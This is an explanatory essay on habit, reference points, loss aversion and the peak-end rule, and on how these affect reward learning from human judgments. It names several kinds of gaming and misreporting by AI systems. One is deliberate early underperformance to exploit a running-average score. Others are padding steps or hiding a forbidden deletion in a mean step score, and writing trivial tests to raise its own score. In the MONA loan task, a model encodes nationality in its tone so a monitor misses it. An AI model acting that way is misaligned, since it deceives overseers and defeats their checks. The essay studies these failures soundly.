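Habit models show that one number can sometimes summarize a long history. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out in general how far a history can be compressed, with the habit stock as one example. A running average suits things that matter by their amount and fade with time, such as how many messages a user has received lately. It is poorly suited to recording whether a colleague has agreed to a deletion. With a = 0.8, a yes from ten weeks ago would have a weight of only 3%, but the agent needs a record of whether the permission still stands.

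A capable agent is also likely to manage its own habit stock. The phone users knew about their habits but mostly failed to plan around them, while an agent that optimises its total score over many steps is closer to Becker and Murphy's planner. If its owner scores each week's work against the agent's running average, the agent gains by starting slowly and saving its best work for the end, as in the division into 4.1, 4.9 and 8.9. An owner who wanted steady improvement would instead get deliberate underperformance in the early weeks. If the score depends on a user's habits, the agent has a reason to manage those too.

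Habits also make early choices expensive to reverse. Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young (2022), in *Optimal Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint*, consider a person who refuses to let consumption fall below a fraction α of habit. To avoid running out of money, the person needs wealth of at least

α / (r + ρ(1 − α))

times the habit, where r is the interest rate and ρ is the speed at which the habit follows consumption. If r is 4% and the person accepts no fall at all (α = 1), the minimum is 25 times the habit. Getting used to $50,000 a year instead of $40,000 therefore raises the wealth needed from $1 million to $1.25 million, on top of the money already spent. If the person accepts a fall to 80% of habit, and ρ is 0.2, the minimum drops to 10 times the habit. A little tolerance for falling short buys a lot of freedom to change course.

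Whether the agent can escape an early choice depends on how quickly its memory of past choices fades. *By Force of Habit* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) models someone choosing where to have lunch. All the restaurants are equally good to begin with, but each visit to one makes it more attractive to the diner. If the influence of past visits fades quickly, as it does in a running average, the diner eventually goes somewhere else, though this may take a very long time. If it fades slowly enough, there is a real chance that the diner keeps going to the same restaurant forever.

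Suppose an owner wants a predictable assistant and deducts (c − h)² from its score each week, where c is 1 if it sends a certain report and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the running average with a = 0.9. After one report, h is 0.1 and the deduction for skipping the next one is 0.01. After fifty reports, the deduction for skipping is 0.99. Obeying an instruction to stop would therefore barely lower the score in the second week, but after fifty reports it would bring nearly the largest possible deduction. If the assistant stops anyway, the weekly deduction falls to 0.12 after ten weeks. If the owner had used the highest past value of c as the standard instead of the average, the deduction would stay at 1 forever.

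## How do reference points enter people's preferences, and who can move them?

A habit is one kind of *reference point*, the level against which a result counts as a gain or a loss. People also compare results with what they already have, what they were aiming for and what they expected. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based *prospect theory*, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, on the claims that people judge results by the change from a reference point rather than by their final wealth, and that a loss weighs more with them than a gain of equal size, which is called *loss aversion*.

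### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the value of a change x as

v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^β if x is a loss.

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so the second $50 of a gain or loss matters less than the first. The loss-aversion coefficient λ sets how much more losses count than gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated medians of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ from the choices of 25 graduate students.

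With these numbers, a choice can reverse when only its description changes. Suppose someone can end up with $50 for certain, or flip a coin and end up with either $100 or nothing. Starting from nothing, the certain option is a gain of $50, with a value of 50^0.88 = 31.3. The coin flip has half the value of a $100 gain, which is 28.8, so the person takes the $50. Now suppose the person first receives $100 and gets used to having it. The certain option is then a loss of $50, with a value of −70.4, and the coin flip has half the value of a $100 loss, which is −64.7. The person now prefers to flip the coin, although the final amounts are the same.

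The students' own answers show the same reversal. They valued an even chance to win $100 at a median of $36, so they would have preferred a certain $50. They considered an even chance to lose $100 as bad as a certain loss of $42, so they would have preferred that chance to a certain loss of $50.

Loss aversion doesn't cause this reversal, because λ multiplies both options equally when both are losses. Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the students wanted an equal chance of winning $61, and to risk $100 they wanted $202. In another question, when the possible loss grew from $20 to $50, they needed the possible gain to grow by $62 to make up for it. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every amount, which removed any possible loss, the students needed an increase of only $29.

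An objective that depends only on final wealth can't produce these choices. The reference point has to be part of the augmented state, so it matters how that point is set and who can change it.

### Five candidates

Consider a translator who earns $54,000 this year. Whether that is good news depends on the comparison.

| Reference point | Level | $54,000 counts as | What moves the reference point |
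|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (last year's pay) | $52,000 | A gain of $2,000 | Any change that lasts |
| Past peak | $60,000 | A loss of $6,000 | Only a new record |
| Goal | $55,000 | A loss of $1,000 | The translator, by setting a new goal |
| Other people (a colleague's pay) | $50,000 | A gain of $4,000 | News about the colleague, or comparison with someone else |
| Expectation | $58,000 | A loss of $4,000 | A believable promise or forecast |

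Designers face a similar choice when they pick the baseline for an AI agent's side-effect penalty.

Most early research took the status quo as the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argue that expectations usually predict behavior better, and that the two are easy to confuse because people in experiments mostly expect to keep what they have. Missing a concert disappoints someone who expected to attend but not someone who never planned to go, although the status quo is the same for both. Shopkeepers don't feel the sale of a pair of shoes as a loss, because they expected to sell them.

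This could explain why the *endowment effect*, in which people value an object more once they own it, is weaker among some traders. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a field experiment by John List, who found the effect in inexperienced sports card collectors but only a small, statistically insignificant effect in experienced ones. The experienced collectors may have expected to trade away whatever they received.

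### A plan that sets its own standard

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person gets *consumption utility* from what they have and *gain-loss utility* from comparing it with what they expected. They compare each kind of good separately, so a shopper can gain shoes and lose money in the same purchase. Gain-loss utility adds η times the consumption utility of each gain and subtracts ηλ times that of each loss.

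If the person expected several possible results, the model compares the actual result with each of them, weighted by its probability. For example, someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 has a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100.

The expectations that set a person's reference point come from the recent past. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-awaited $100 isn't coming will believe the news at once but still feel the loss.

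These expectations include what people expect themselves to do. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore require that following a plan be the person's best choice when their reference point is the expectation of following it. They call such a plan a *personal equilibrium*. If the person would rather do something else, they shouldn't have expected to follow the plan.

More than one plan can pass. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper and costs $150, with η = 1 and λ = 3. (Losses count three times as much as gains here, but money also has its ordinary value. An unexpected loss of $1 therefore costs 4 in total and an unexpected gain of $1 brings 2, which gives a ratio of two to one in actual choices.)

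| | Buys | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy | 100 − 150 = −50 | −300 (shoes lost) + 150 (money gained) = −150 |
| Expected not to buy | −50 + 100 (shoes gained) − 450 (money lost) = −400 | 0 |

A shopper who expected to buy the shoes does so, because buying scores −50 and not buying scores −150. A shopper who expected not to buy them keeps the money, because that scores 0 and buying scores −400. At any price from $50 to $200, shoppers do whatever they expected to do, which can lead them to overpay or to pass up a bargain. At $75, for example, the shoes are a bargain, but someone who didn't expect to buy them would score −100 by doing so.

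If several plans pass the test, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person picks the one with the highest expected utility, which they call the *preferred personal equilibrium*. That plan is not to buy at $150 and to buy at $75. When nothing is uncertain, this rule leads to the same choices as consumption utility alone, so reference points affect behavior only if the person gets stuck with a worse plan.

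Uncertain prices change this. Suppose the shopper expects the shoes to be either free or too expensive to buy. If the price turns out to be in between, the shopper will pay up to $55 if the chance of free shoes was 10%, and up to $95 if it was 90%. A shopper who was more confident of getting the shoes has more to lose by going without them, which Kőszegi and Rabin call the *attachment effect*.

The price the shopper expected also matters. Someone who was sure of buying the shoes for $40 will pay up to $120 if the price turns out to be higher, while someone who was sure of paying $20 will pay only up to $110, because any given price is a larger loss compared with $20. Kőszegi and Rabin use the two effects to explain the car dealers' trick of promising a very low price and raising it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. The trick can backfire if the promised price is so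 low that the real one looks terrible.

### Do expectations really set the reference point?

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, review several tests, including an experiment by Abeler and colleagues. People did a boring task for as long as they liked, and a coin flip then decided whether they received their earnings or a fixed amount, which was €3.50 for one group and €7 for the other. A significant number stopped when their earnings exactly matched the fixed amount, which suggests they were avoiding a result that would feel like a loss.

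Ericson and Fuster found that people would pay 20–30% more for an object if their earlier chance of being able to get it had been 80–90% rather than 10–20%. Smith ran a similar experiment and did not find the effect. Several later experiments by other researchers also found limited or contradictory results.

These failures may come from assuming that everyone is loss-averse. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people are *gain-seeking*, meaning they give more weight to gains than to losses. The theory predicts that they will respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so an average over everyone can hide both responses.

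To test this, they first asked 500 people at a laboratory in San Diego how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at different pay rates. Some rates were fixed, and others depended on chance but had the same average. People who offered to do less work when the rate was uncertain counted as loss-averse. By this measure, 29% of those with usable results were gain-seeking.

The same people then chose how much to work under two further pay schemes. Both gave them a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a task. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In the "high" scheme they had a 45% chance of getting $20 and a 5% chance of getting nothing, and in the "low" scheme these chances were reversed. An extra task earned the same in both schemes, so people whose reference point ignores expectations should work the same amount in each. But a loss-averse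 person who expects $20 will see small earnings as a loss and work more to reduce it.

People chose to work about 26% more in the high scheme. The difference was larger for more loss-averse people, although the correlation was only 0.18. The gain-seekers also worked slightly more on average in the high scheme, though they should have worked less.

The second experiment gave 1,024 people in Bonn an object, such as a thermos, and offered to exchange it for another. One group faced a 50% chance that the exchange would happen whatever they chose. That should make loss-averse people less attached to the original object and more willing to exchange it, and gain-seekers less willing. In this experiment, gain-seekers who faced that chance were indeed less willing to exchange.

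Together, the two experiments are good evidence that expectations influence the reference point, but not that they alone determine it. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that the status quo, attention and slow adjustment may also influence it. Their explanation for the earlier failures is plausible, but it can't be confirmed for experiments that didn't measure each person's attitude to losses.

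Field evidence comes largely from people who choose their own working hours. Kőszegi and Rabin cite several studies in which New York taxi drivers who had earned more early in the day tended to stop sooner, as if they had a daily income target. But stadium vendors were more likely to work on days when they could expect good earnings, and bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when their commission rose. These findings are consistent if the target is the income a worker expects, because an unexpectedly good morning puts a driver ahead of the target, while a predictably good day raises the target too.

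Researchers have disputed the taxi evidence, partly over whether a target that varies from day to day explains anything. Crawford and Meng later proposed that drivers expect both a certain income and a certain number of hours, and showed that this could reconcile the conflicting findings.

### How loss-averse are people?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The mean is a little below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25.

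Two smaller reviews found lower values for loss aversion, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One covered 17 studies of financial gambles and estimated 1.31. The other covered 33 studies of consumers' brand choices and estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

Even with an average near 2, many people may not be loss-averse. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite work by Chapman and colleagues, who found that about 22% of people in earlier laboratory studies were gain-seeking, compared with up to 59% in samples of the general population. Laboratory studies mostly use students, so they may overestimate how common loss aversion is.

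A person's loss-aversion coefficient may not carry over from one kind of choice to another. In the San Diego experiment, people's loss aversion in gambles for money had a correlation of only 0.09 with their loss aversion in choices about work, and it didn't predict how they responded to the two pay schemes. Anyone who fits an AI system's model of a user to that user's choices between gambles should be cautious about applying it to other kinds of choices.

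### A seller who creates the expectation

Sellers can profit from moving a customer's reference point without lying. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a shop with no competitors announces how often it will charge each price and keeps to it. The customer fully understands the policy and chooses the best of the plans they know they would follow, but still ends up worse off than if the shop didn't exist.

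Suppose the same shoes are worth $100 to a customer, with η = 1 and λ = 3. The shop charges $45 on a quarter of days and $125 on the rest, and the customer can't tell in advance which price it will be. The customer has three plans to consider.

A plan never to buy would give the customer a utility of 0, but the customer can't stick to it. Someone who expected never to buy would still buy at $45, because buying gives 55 in consumption utility, plus 100 for gaining the shoes, minus 135 for losing the money, for a total of 20.

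The customer could follow a plan to buy only at the sale price, but it leaves them unsure whether they will get the shoes. The consumption utility is 13.75, a quarter of the $55 saving. Uncertainty about the shoes subtracts 37.5, because the possible losses count three times as much as the possible gains. Uncertainty about spending subtracts another 16.9, for a total of about −40.6.

Always buying removes the uncertainty about getting the shoes. The average price is $105, so the consumption utility is −5, and uncertainty about the price subtracts another 30, for a total of −35. This is the best plan that the customer will carry out, so they buy every time and pay more on average than the shoes are worth to them.

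The sales lead the customer to expect to own the shoes, and the customer then pays the regular price to avoid disappointment. On a sale day, the customer takes existing expectations as given and ignores how the habit of buying at sale prices affects them. Heidhues and Kőszegi call the policy manipulative because it leads customers to choose something they would have preferred to rule out in advance.

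The shop can do better still by varying the sale price. Once the customer expects to buy at the lowest price, they are a little more attached to the shoes and can't resist buying at a slightly higher price, which increases their attachment further. With the same values of η and λ, the most profitable policy has sale prices spread between $50 and about $81 and a single regular price of about $147. The regular price stays fixed because uncertainty about it would make customers less willing to pay it.

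Competition removes the incentive to manipulate customers. If two shops announce their policies before customers decide which one to visit, customers avoid the manipulative one, and both shops end up charging a fixed price equal to their costs. Customers are also protected when checking the price is very burdensome, because they can then stick to a plan of staying at home. The method also depends on loss aversion. A gain-seeking customer would enjoy not knowing whether they would get the shoes, so they would have no reason to pay $125 for certainty.

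Supermarket prices do show this pattern. They often drop briefly and then return to the same regular price, which changes about once a year on average. But Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no compelling evidence that their mechanism matters more than others, such as shops using sales to reach customers who wouldn't pay the regular price. The model is more convincing as proof that people can be manipulated this way even when they are fully informed.

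### Setting goals for oneself

People also move their own reference points. Suppose a student thinks each practice exam adds 10 points of future benefit, while the effort subtracts 1 point for the first exam, 2 for the second, and so on. When planning ahead, the student wants to do ten. When the time comes, the future benefit seems half as large, so the student stops after five.

Suppose the student sets a goal, and each exam short of it feels like a loss of 3 points. The next exam then seems worth 8 points instead of 5, so the student continues to the eighth. A goal of eight works perfectly, but a goal of ten produces no more work, because the student still stops at eight and also feels the loss of falling two short.

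*Self-regulation through Goal Setting* (Koch and Nafziger, 2011) models this kind of self-control. In the model, goals work by making failure painful, and they increase motivation only up to a point. The student's earlier self acts like the shop by choosing a standard that will change what the later self wants to do, but the earlier self is trying to help the later one.

*Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill, Prowse and Rush, 2020) reports field experiments on goal setting with about 4,000 college students. Asking students to set a goal for how many online practice exams they would complete led them to complete more. Asking them to set a goal for their course performance had no discernible effect on it. One explanation is that students control how many practice exams they take, whereas a grade also depends on luck and comes long after the effort.

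A goal that people set for themselves motivates them only if they can't easily lower it later. The same problem arises for an AI agent that can change the standard it is judged by.

### Should gains and losses count towards welfare?

Economists disagree over whether gain-loss utility is part of how well someone's life goes or a mistake that a good adviser would help them correct. Kőszegi and Rabin's model counts it as part of welfare. Missing a concert hurts someone who was looking forward to it, and it would be strange to leave that hurt out of a measure of their welfare.

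But counting gain-loss utility fully would give an adviser, or an AI agent, trying to maximise the total good reason to lower people's expectations. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the translator who earned $54,000 after expecting $58,000 has a gain-loss utility of −12,000. If someone had persuaded the translator to expect only $50,000, it would have been +4,000 with the same pay.

Kőszegi and Rabin themselves doubt that people's choices reflect their true well-being, partly because people consider decisions one at a time. Suppose losses count double and someone is offered a coin-flip bet that wins $15 or loses $10. A single bet scores 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so the person refuses it. Ten such bets judged together score about +19 and lose money only 17% of the time. Someone who refuses each bet as it comes turns down ten bets they would have accepted together.

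The other reason is that people underestimate how quickly they will get used to a loss. A shopper who pays $125 for the shoes may be paying to prevent a disappointment that would have faded by the next morning.

The answer changes how much harm the shop does. If the customer's feelings of gain and loss count in full, the shop's pricing policy leaves them 35 points worse off per visit. If those feelings are a mistake, the customer loses only $5, the amount by which the average price exceeds the value of the shoes. The answer also changes how to advise a shopper who passes up the $75 shoes because they hadn't planned to buy any. If the feelings are a mistake, a good adviser would tell the shopper to buy the shoes at once. If the feelings count in full, buying on the spot would make the shopper worse off, so the adviser should suggest planning to buy them on the next visit.

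## How well do people and models grade whole trajectories?

Designers rarely write down a score for every course of events an agent might produce. More often they show people examples, ask which are better, and train a model to predict the answers. The agent then pursues whatever standard those people applied, including their mistakes. One mistake psychologists have documented in detail is that people looking back on an experience give a lot of weight to its most intense and last moments, and hardly any to how long it went on.

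### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. 22 of the 32 chose the long trial, even though it added 30 seconds of pain.

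During both trials the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short one. This pattern is predicted by the *peak-end rule*, which is that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense and last moments. The two trials were about equally bad at their worst, but for most students the long one ended more mildly.

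On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice, a pattern psychologists call *duration neglect*. Kahneman and colleagues consider the choice a mistake because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water.

People make the same mistake when they judge someone else's experience, which is closer to what a person grading an AI agent does. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw ratings of another person's discomfort, one for each five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series contains five more minutes of discomfort. In a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, the doctors' and nurses' overall judgments reflected the worst and last moments, as the patients' did, and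 were unrelated to duration.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the end of the procedure less painful. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, they rated the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. Over roughly the next five years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and test findings.

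The trial's averages fit the peak-end rule well. Pain at the worst moment was almost the same in both groups (8.0 and 8.1), so the average of peak and end was about 0.45 points lower in the group with the gentler ending. That group's remembered rating was 0.5 points lower, while its average pain was only 0.2 points lower. This comparison is rough because the patients used different scales during and after the procedure. Among individual patients, however, remembered pain correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the peak (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33). Its correlation with duration was again very weak (0.10).

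In a later paper, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's overall ratings. The plain average of all the moments correlated about as strongly. Since a painful hour usually has a painful peak, correlations alone can't show whether people use the peak-end average or the plain average. They may use both. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task.

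The rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that it weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, and that people judge whole days mostly by their average, largely ignoring how the day ended. Julian Scharbert and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of the question matters too. Duration neglect seems sturdier, since the meta-analysis found essentially no effect of duration. Someone who grades a customer-service agent from memory may therefore barely notice whether a customer waited ten minutes or an hour.

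### Should the order of events count?

People also care about order when they plan ahead. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), asked people about free dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant. Most of those who preferred French food wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when offered both dinners, a majority put the Greek one first. Someone who only discounted the future would have the French dinner first. Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people who see events as a sequence want it to improve, and that this preference weakens when the events are too far apart to feel like a sequence.

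Their model starts with the sum of the utilities and adds a bonus for waiting. At each date, it compares what the person has received so far with what an even spread would have provided. Take the utilities 1, 2, 3. An even spread would have provided 2 by the first date and 4 by the second, while this sequence has provided 1 and 3, so it is behind by one point both times. If each point counts for half, the bonus is 1 and the sequence scores 7. The reverse order, 3, 2, 1, is ahead by one point both times and scores 5. (A further term covers people's liking for evenness.)

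Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin defend a plain sum in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They prove that the total value of an experience is a sum over its moments if three conditions hold:

- Adding a period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant makes no difference.
- Making a moment better never makes the whole worse.
- Replacing one part with a part that is better on its own makes the whole better.

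The people who preferred 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8 broke these conditions, because they thought five unpleasant minutes at the end were better than five neutral ones.

The sum ignores order, but each moment's value can still reflect what came before it, as with an augmented state. If looking forward to the French dinner is pleasant, that pleasure counts in the weeks when the diner feels it. The diners who put the Greek restaurant first may therefore have been right even by the standard of the sum. The students are harder to defend that way, because they had reported how they felt throughout both trials, and the long one contained more discomfort.

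The argument covers only experiences, though, and a judge may care about other things. An agent that deletes a file and then asks for permission takes the same two actions as one that asks first, but the order matters even if nobody feels any worse. So before correcting for a judge's sensitivity to order, a designer has to know whether it is a bias or something the task requires.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

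In the usual method, a judge sees two *segments*, which are short stretches of a trajectory, and picks the better one. The designer assumes that the judge gives each segment a score and usually picks the higher one:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Training starts with a guess at the reward for each step, computes these probabilities, and adjusts the rewards to make the judge's actual choices as likely as possible. The agent then learns to maximise the resulting reward.

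The most common assumption is that the score is the segment's *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. This assumption fails for a judge who follows the peak-end rule. If the judge prefers discomfort levels of 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8, a sum can match that preference only if the period at level 4 earns a positive reward. An agent trained on that reward would have a reason to prolong mild discomfort.

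Showing judges only segments of equal length avoids this problem but leaves another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding the same constant to every step's reward then doesn't change the predicted choices. A reward of −1 for each step before the goal fits the data exactly as well as +1, even though −1 makes the agent hurry to finish and +1 makes it avoid finishing for as long as it can. The judge's choices don't show which is right, so the designer has to settle it some other way, for example by making every episode the same length.

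### What does the judge compare?

Partial return also ignores where a segment starts and where it leads. Two rival assumptions take these into account by using the *value* V of a state, which is the total reward still to come:

- Regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]. Here V assumes the best possible play, so regret measures how much reward the agent's choices gave up. The judge prefers less of it.
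- Bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end). Here V is whatever the judge expects to happen next, right or wrong.

Suppose a coding agent loses one point for every step and can fix one bug per step. With four bugs left, the value is −4. In segment A, the agent starts with four bugs, makes a useless edit and undoes it. In segment B, it starts with eight bugs and fixes two.

| | Bugs at start | Bugs at end | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
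|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −6 |
| Segment B | 8 | 6 | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| Judge prefers | | | Neither | B (88%) | A (88%) |

All three assumptions are reasonable readings of "which is better?" Someone who asks which agent worked well will choose B, while someone who asks which project is in better shape will choose A. If a designer guesses wrong about which question the judge was answering, the learned reward will be wrong too. Designers can guard against this by comparing segments with the same start and end, because the values then cancel out and all three assumptions give the same ranking.

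Knox and colleagues tested whether partial return or regret better predicts people's choices between segments of a delivery van's route. Fifty people, who had practised the task and knew what each event cost in dollars, made 1,812 choices. Regret did modestly better, typically giving people's actual choices a probability of about 57% (average loss 0.57), compared with 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Even so, it left most of the variation unexplained. With small sets of choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with large sets both models did so every time.

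The regret formula above assumes that each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, Knox and colleagues use a more general version that judges each action by its expected result, which has the advantage of ignoring luck. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The weakness of regret is that it assumes the judge knows the best course of action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers to see it move left. A system that has the grid's real layout and assumes the judge knows it too will conclude that the judge values the left side for its own sake.

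The bootstrapped return avoids this error because the robot uses the choices to learn the judge's rewards and expectations separately. It can then keep the goal and discard the false belief. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated judges who wanted the same thing but disagreed about the layout of a five-by-five grid. The method recovered the same reward from both, though it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to get close, which is a lot for such a small grid. Comparing only segments with the same end made learning faster. The simulated judges followed the bootstrapped return exactly, so the experiment shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs but doesn't show that real people choose this way.

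All three scores also leave out what the agent did before the segment began, which real judges take into account. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people tended to reward an action if the agent had behaved badly until then and punish the same action if it had behaved well, apparently because they were comparing it with the agent's past behaviour. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that 50 evaluators often gave very different feedback to nearly identical stretches of behaviour at different times. Some of this variation may be noise, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't represent a changing standard, so any variation caused by one is also modelled as noise.

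Better presentation can help. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) showed judges two short videos side by side, partly to reduce the peak-end effect. According to *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026), some deep reinforcement learning systems, like people, give too much weight to peaks. This happens because of how they spread credit over earlier steps, and the choice of optimiser can prevent it.

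### Grading the answer or the steps

Designers can grade a language model's final answer with an *outcome reward model*, or each step leading to it with a *process reward model*. For mathematics and code, an exact check can replace the outcome model.

The first large comparison of grading answers with grading steps, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues in 2022, used school-level word problems. Grading only answers produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but training for correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a model that imitated it. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a model to pick the best of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers.

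Training on outcomes alone has since regained popularity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 that way, and infers from OpenAI's publications that OpenAI probably used step rewards as well. Outcome grading is easy and accurate when a program can check the result. But it doesn't distinguish careful successes from reckless ones, such as the successful τ-bench runs in which Cao and colleagues found rule violations.

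Step grading can penalise a violation at the step where it happens. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a medical model this way because a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the model followed the evidence. Its grader credits search steps for looking for the right evidence, and later steps for appraising and applying what the search found. The system then compares each step with other steps the model took in similar situations.

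Labels are the main cost of grading trajectories. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls step-by-step human labels for agents prohibitively expensive and adds that models trained on them often fail on new tasks. It proposes scoring steps by comparing an agent's model before and after reinforcement learning. These scores predicted a run's success much better than existing process reward models or a strong language model acting as judge did. *AttnSR* (2026) also does without labels. It uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps influenced the last one, then divides credit or blame for the result among those steps.

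Both methods are good at identifying which steps contributed to success, but neither adds information about which steps were acceptable, so somebody still has to state the rules of conduct. If an agent succeeds because it skipped an identity check, a method that learns only from results may well give credit for skipping it.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores a coding agent's whole trajectory after the run has finished, using a list of weighted criteria such as whether the agent found the right part of the code and tested its changes. This doesn't require a label for each step, and it can rank two runs that both passed the tests or both failed them. But a single score at the end doesn't identify which step the agent should change.

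Adding up step scores brings back the problem of duration. The guide describes a process reward model in which each step's score is the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. If the final score is the sum, five steps with a 0.9 chance of success earn 4.5 points and ten such steps earn 9, so the agent can gain by adding unnecessary steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) notes that designers typically use either the sum or the mean. Taking the mean removes the reward for padding a good solution, but padding can then hide a bad step. If four steps score 1 and a forbidden deletion scores 0, the mean is 0.8. With nineteen such steps and the same deletion, it is 0.95. Adding a milder ending to the cold-water experience improved people's memory of it in much the same way.

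Graders can also mistake fluent writing for good reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong solution can earn high step scores if each step reads well. Its proposed method adjusts the step scores according to whether the final answer was right, then adds them to the outcome reward. This is sensible in mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check, but it helps less in medicine or customer service, where bad conduct can still lead to a good result.

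### MONA

An agent can also exploit step grading by using an early step to make it easier to score well on a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In one of their tasks, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, and the program's score is the share of them it passes.

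Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, whether thorough or trivial, and the program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests or 1 against trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the points from both steps, so thorough tests lead to 1.6 points and trivial ones to 2. The model therefore learns to write trivial tests, even though every step was graded.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. When the model chooses its tests, trivial and non-trivial ones both earn 1 point, so it has no reason to prefer the trivial ones. An overseer adds approval for steps that seem likely to help later, which keeps the agent from becoming short-sighted. In the terms used for comparing segments, the overseer estimates how much the step raised the value of the situation. The agent can still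 plan ahead, but training only rewards plans that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the test-writing task with both ordinary training and MONA, using the same grades for each. The ordinarily trained model scored highly on its own tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

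The second task is more worrying. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that the expenses left "very little disposable income". The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

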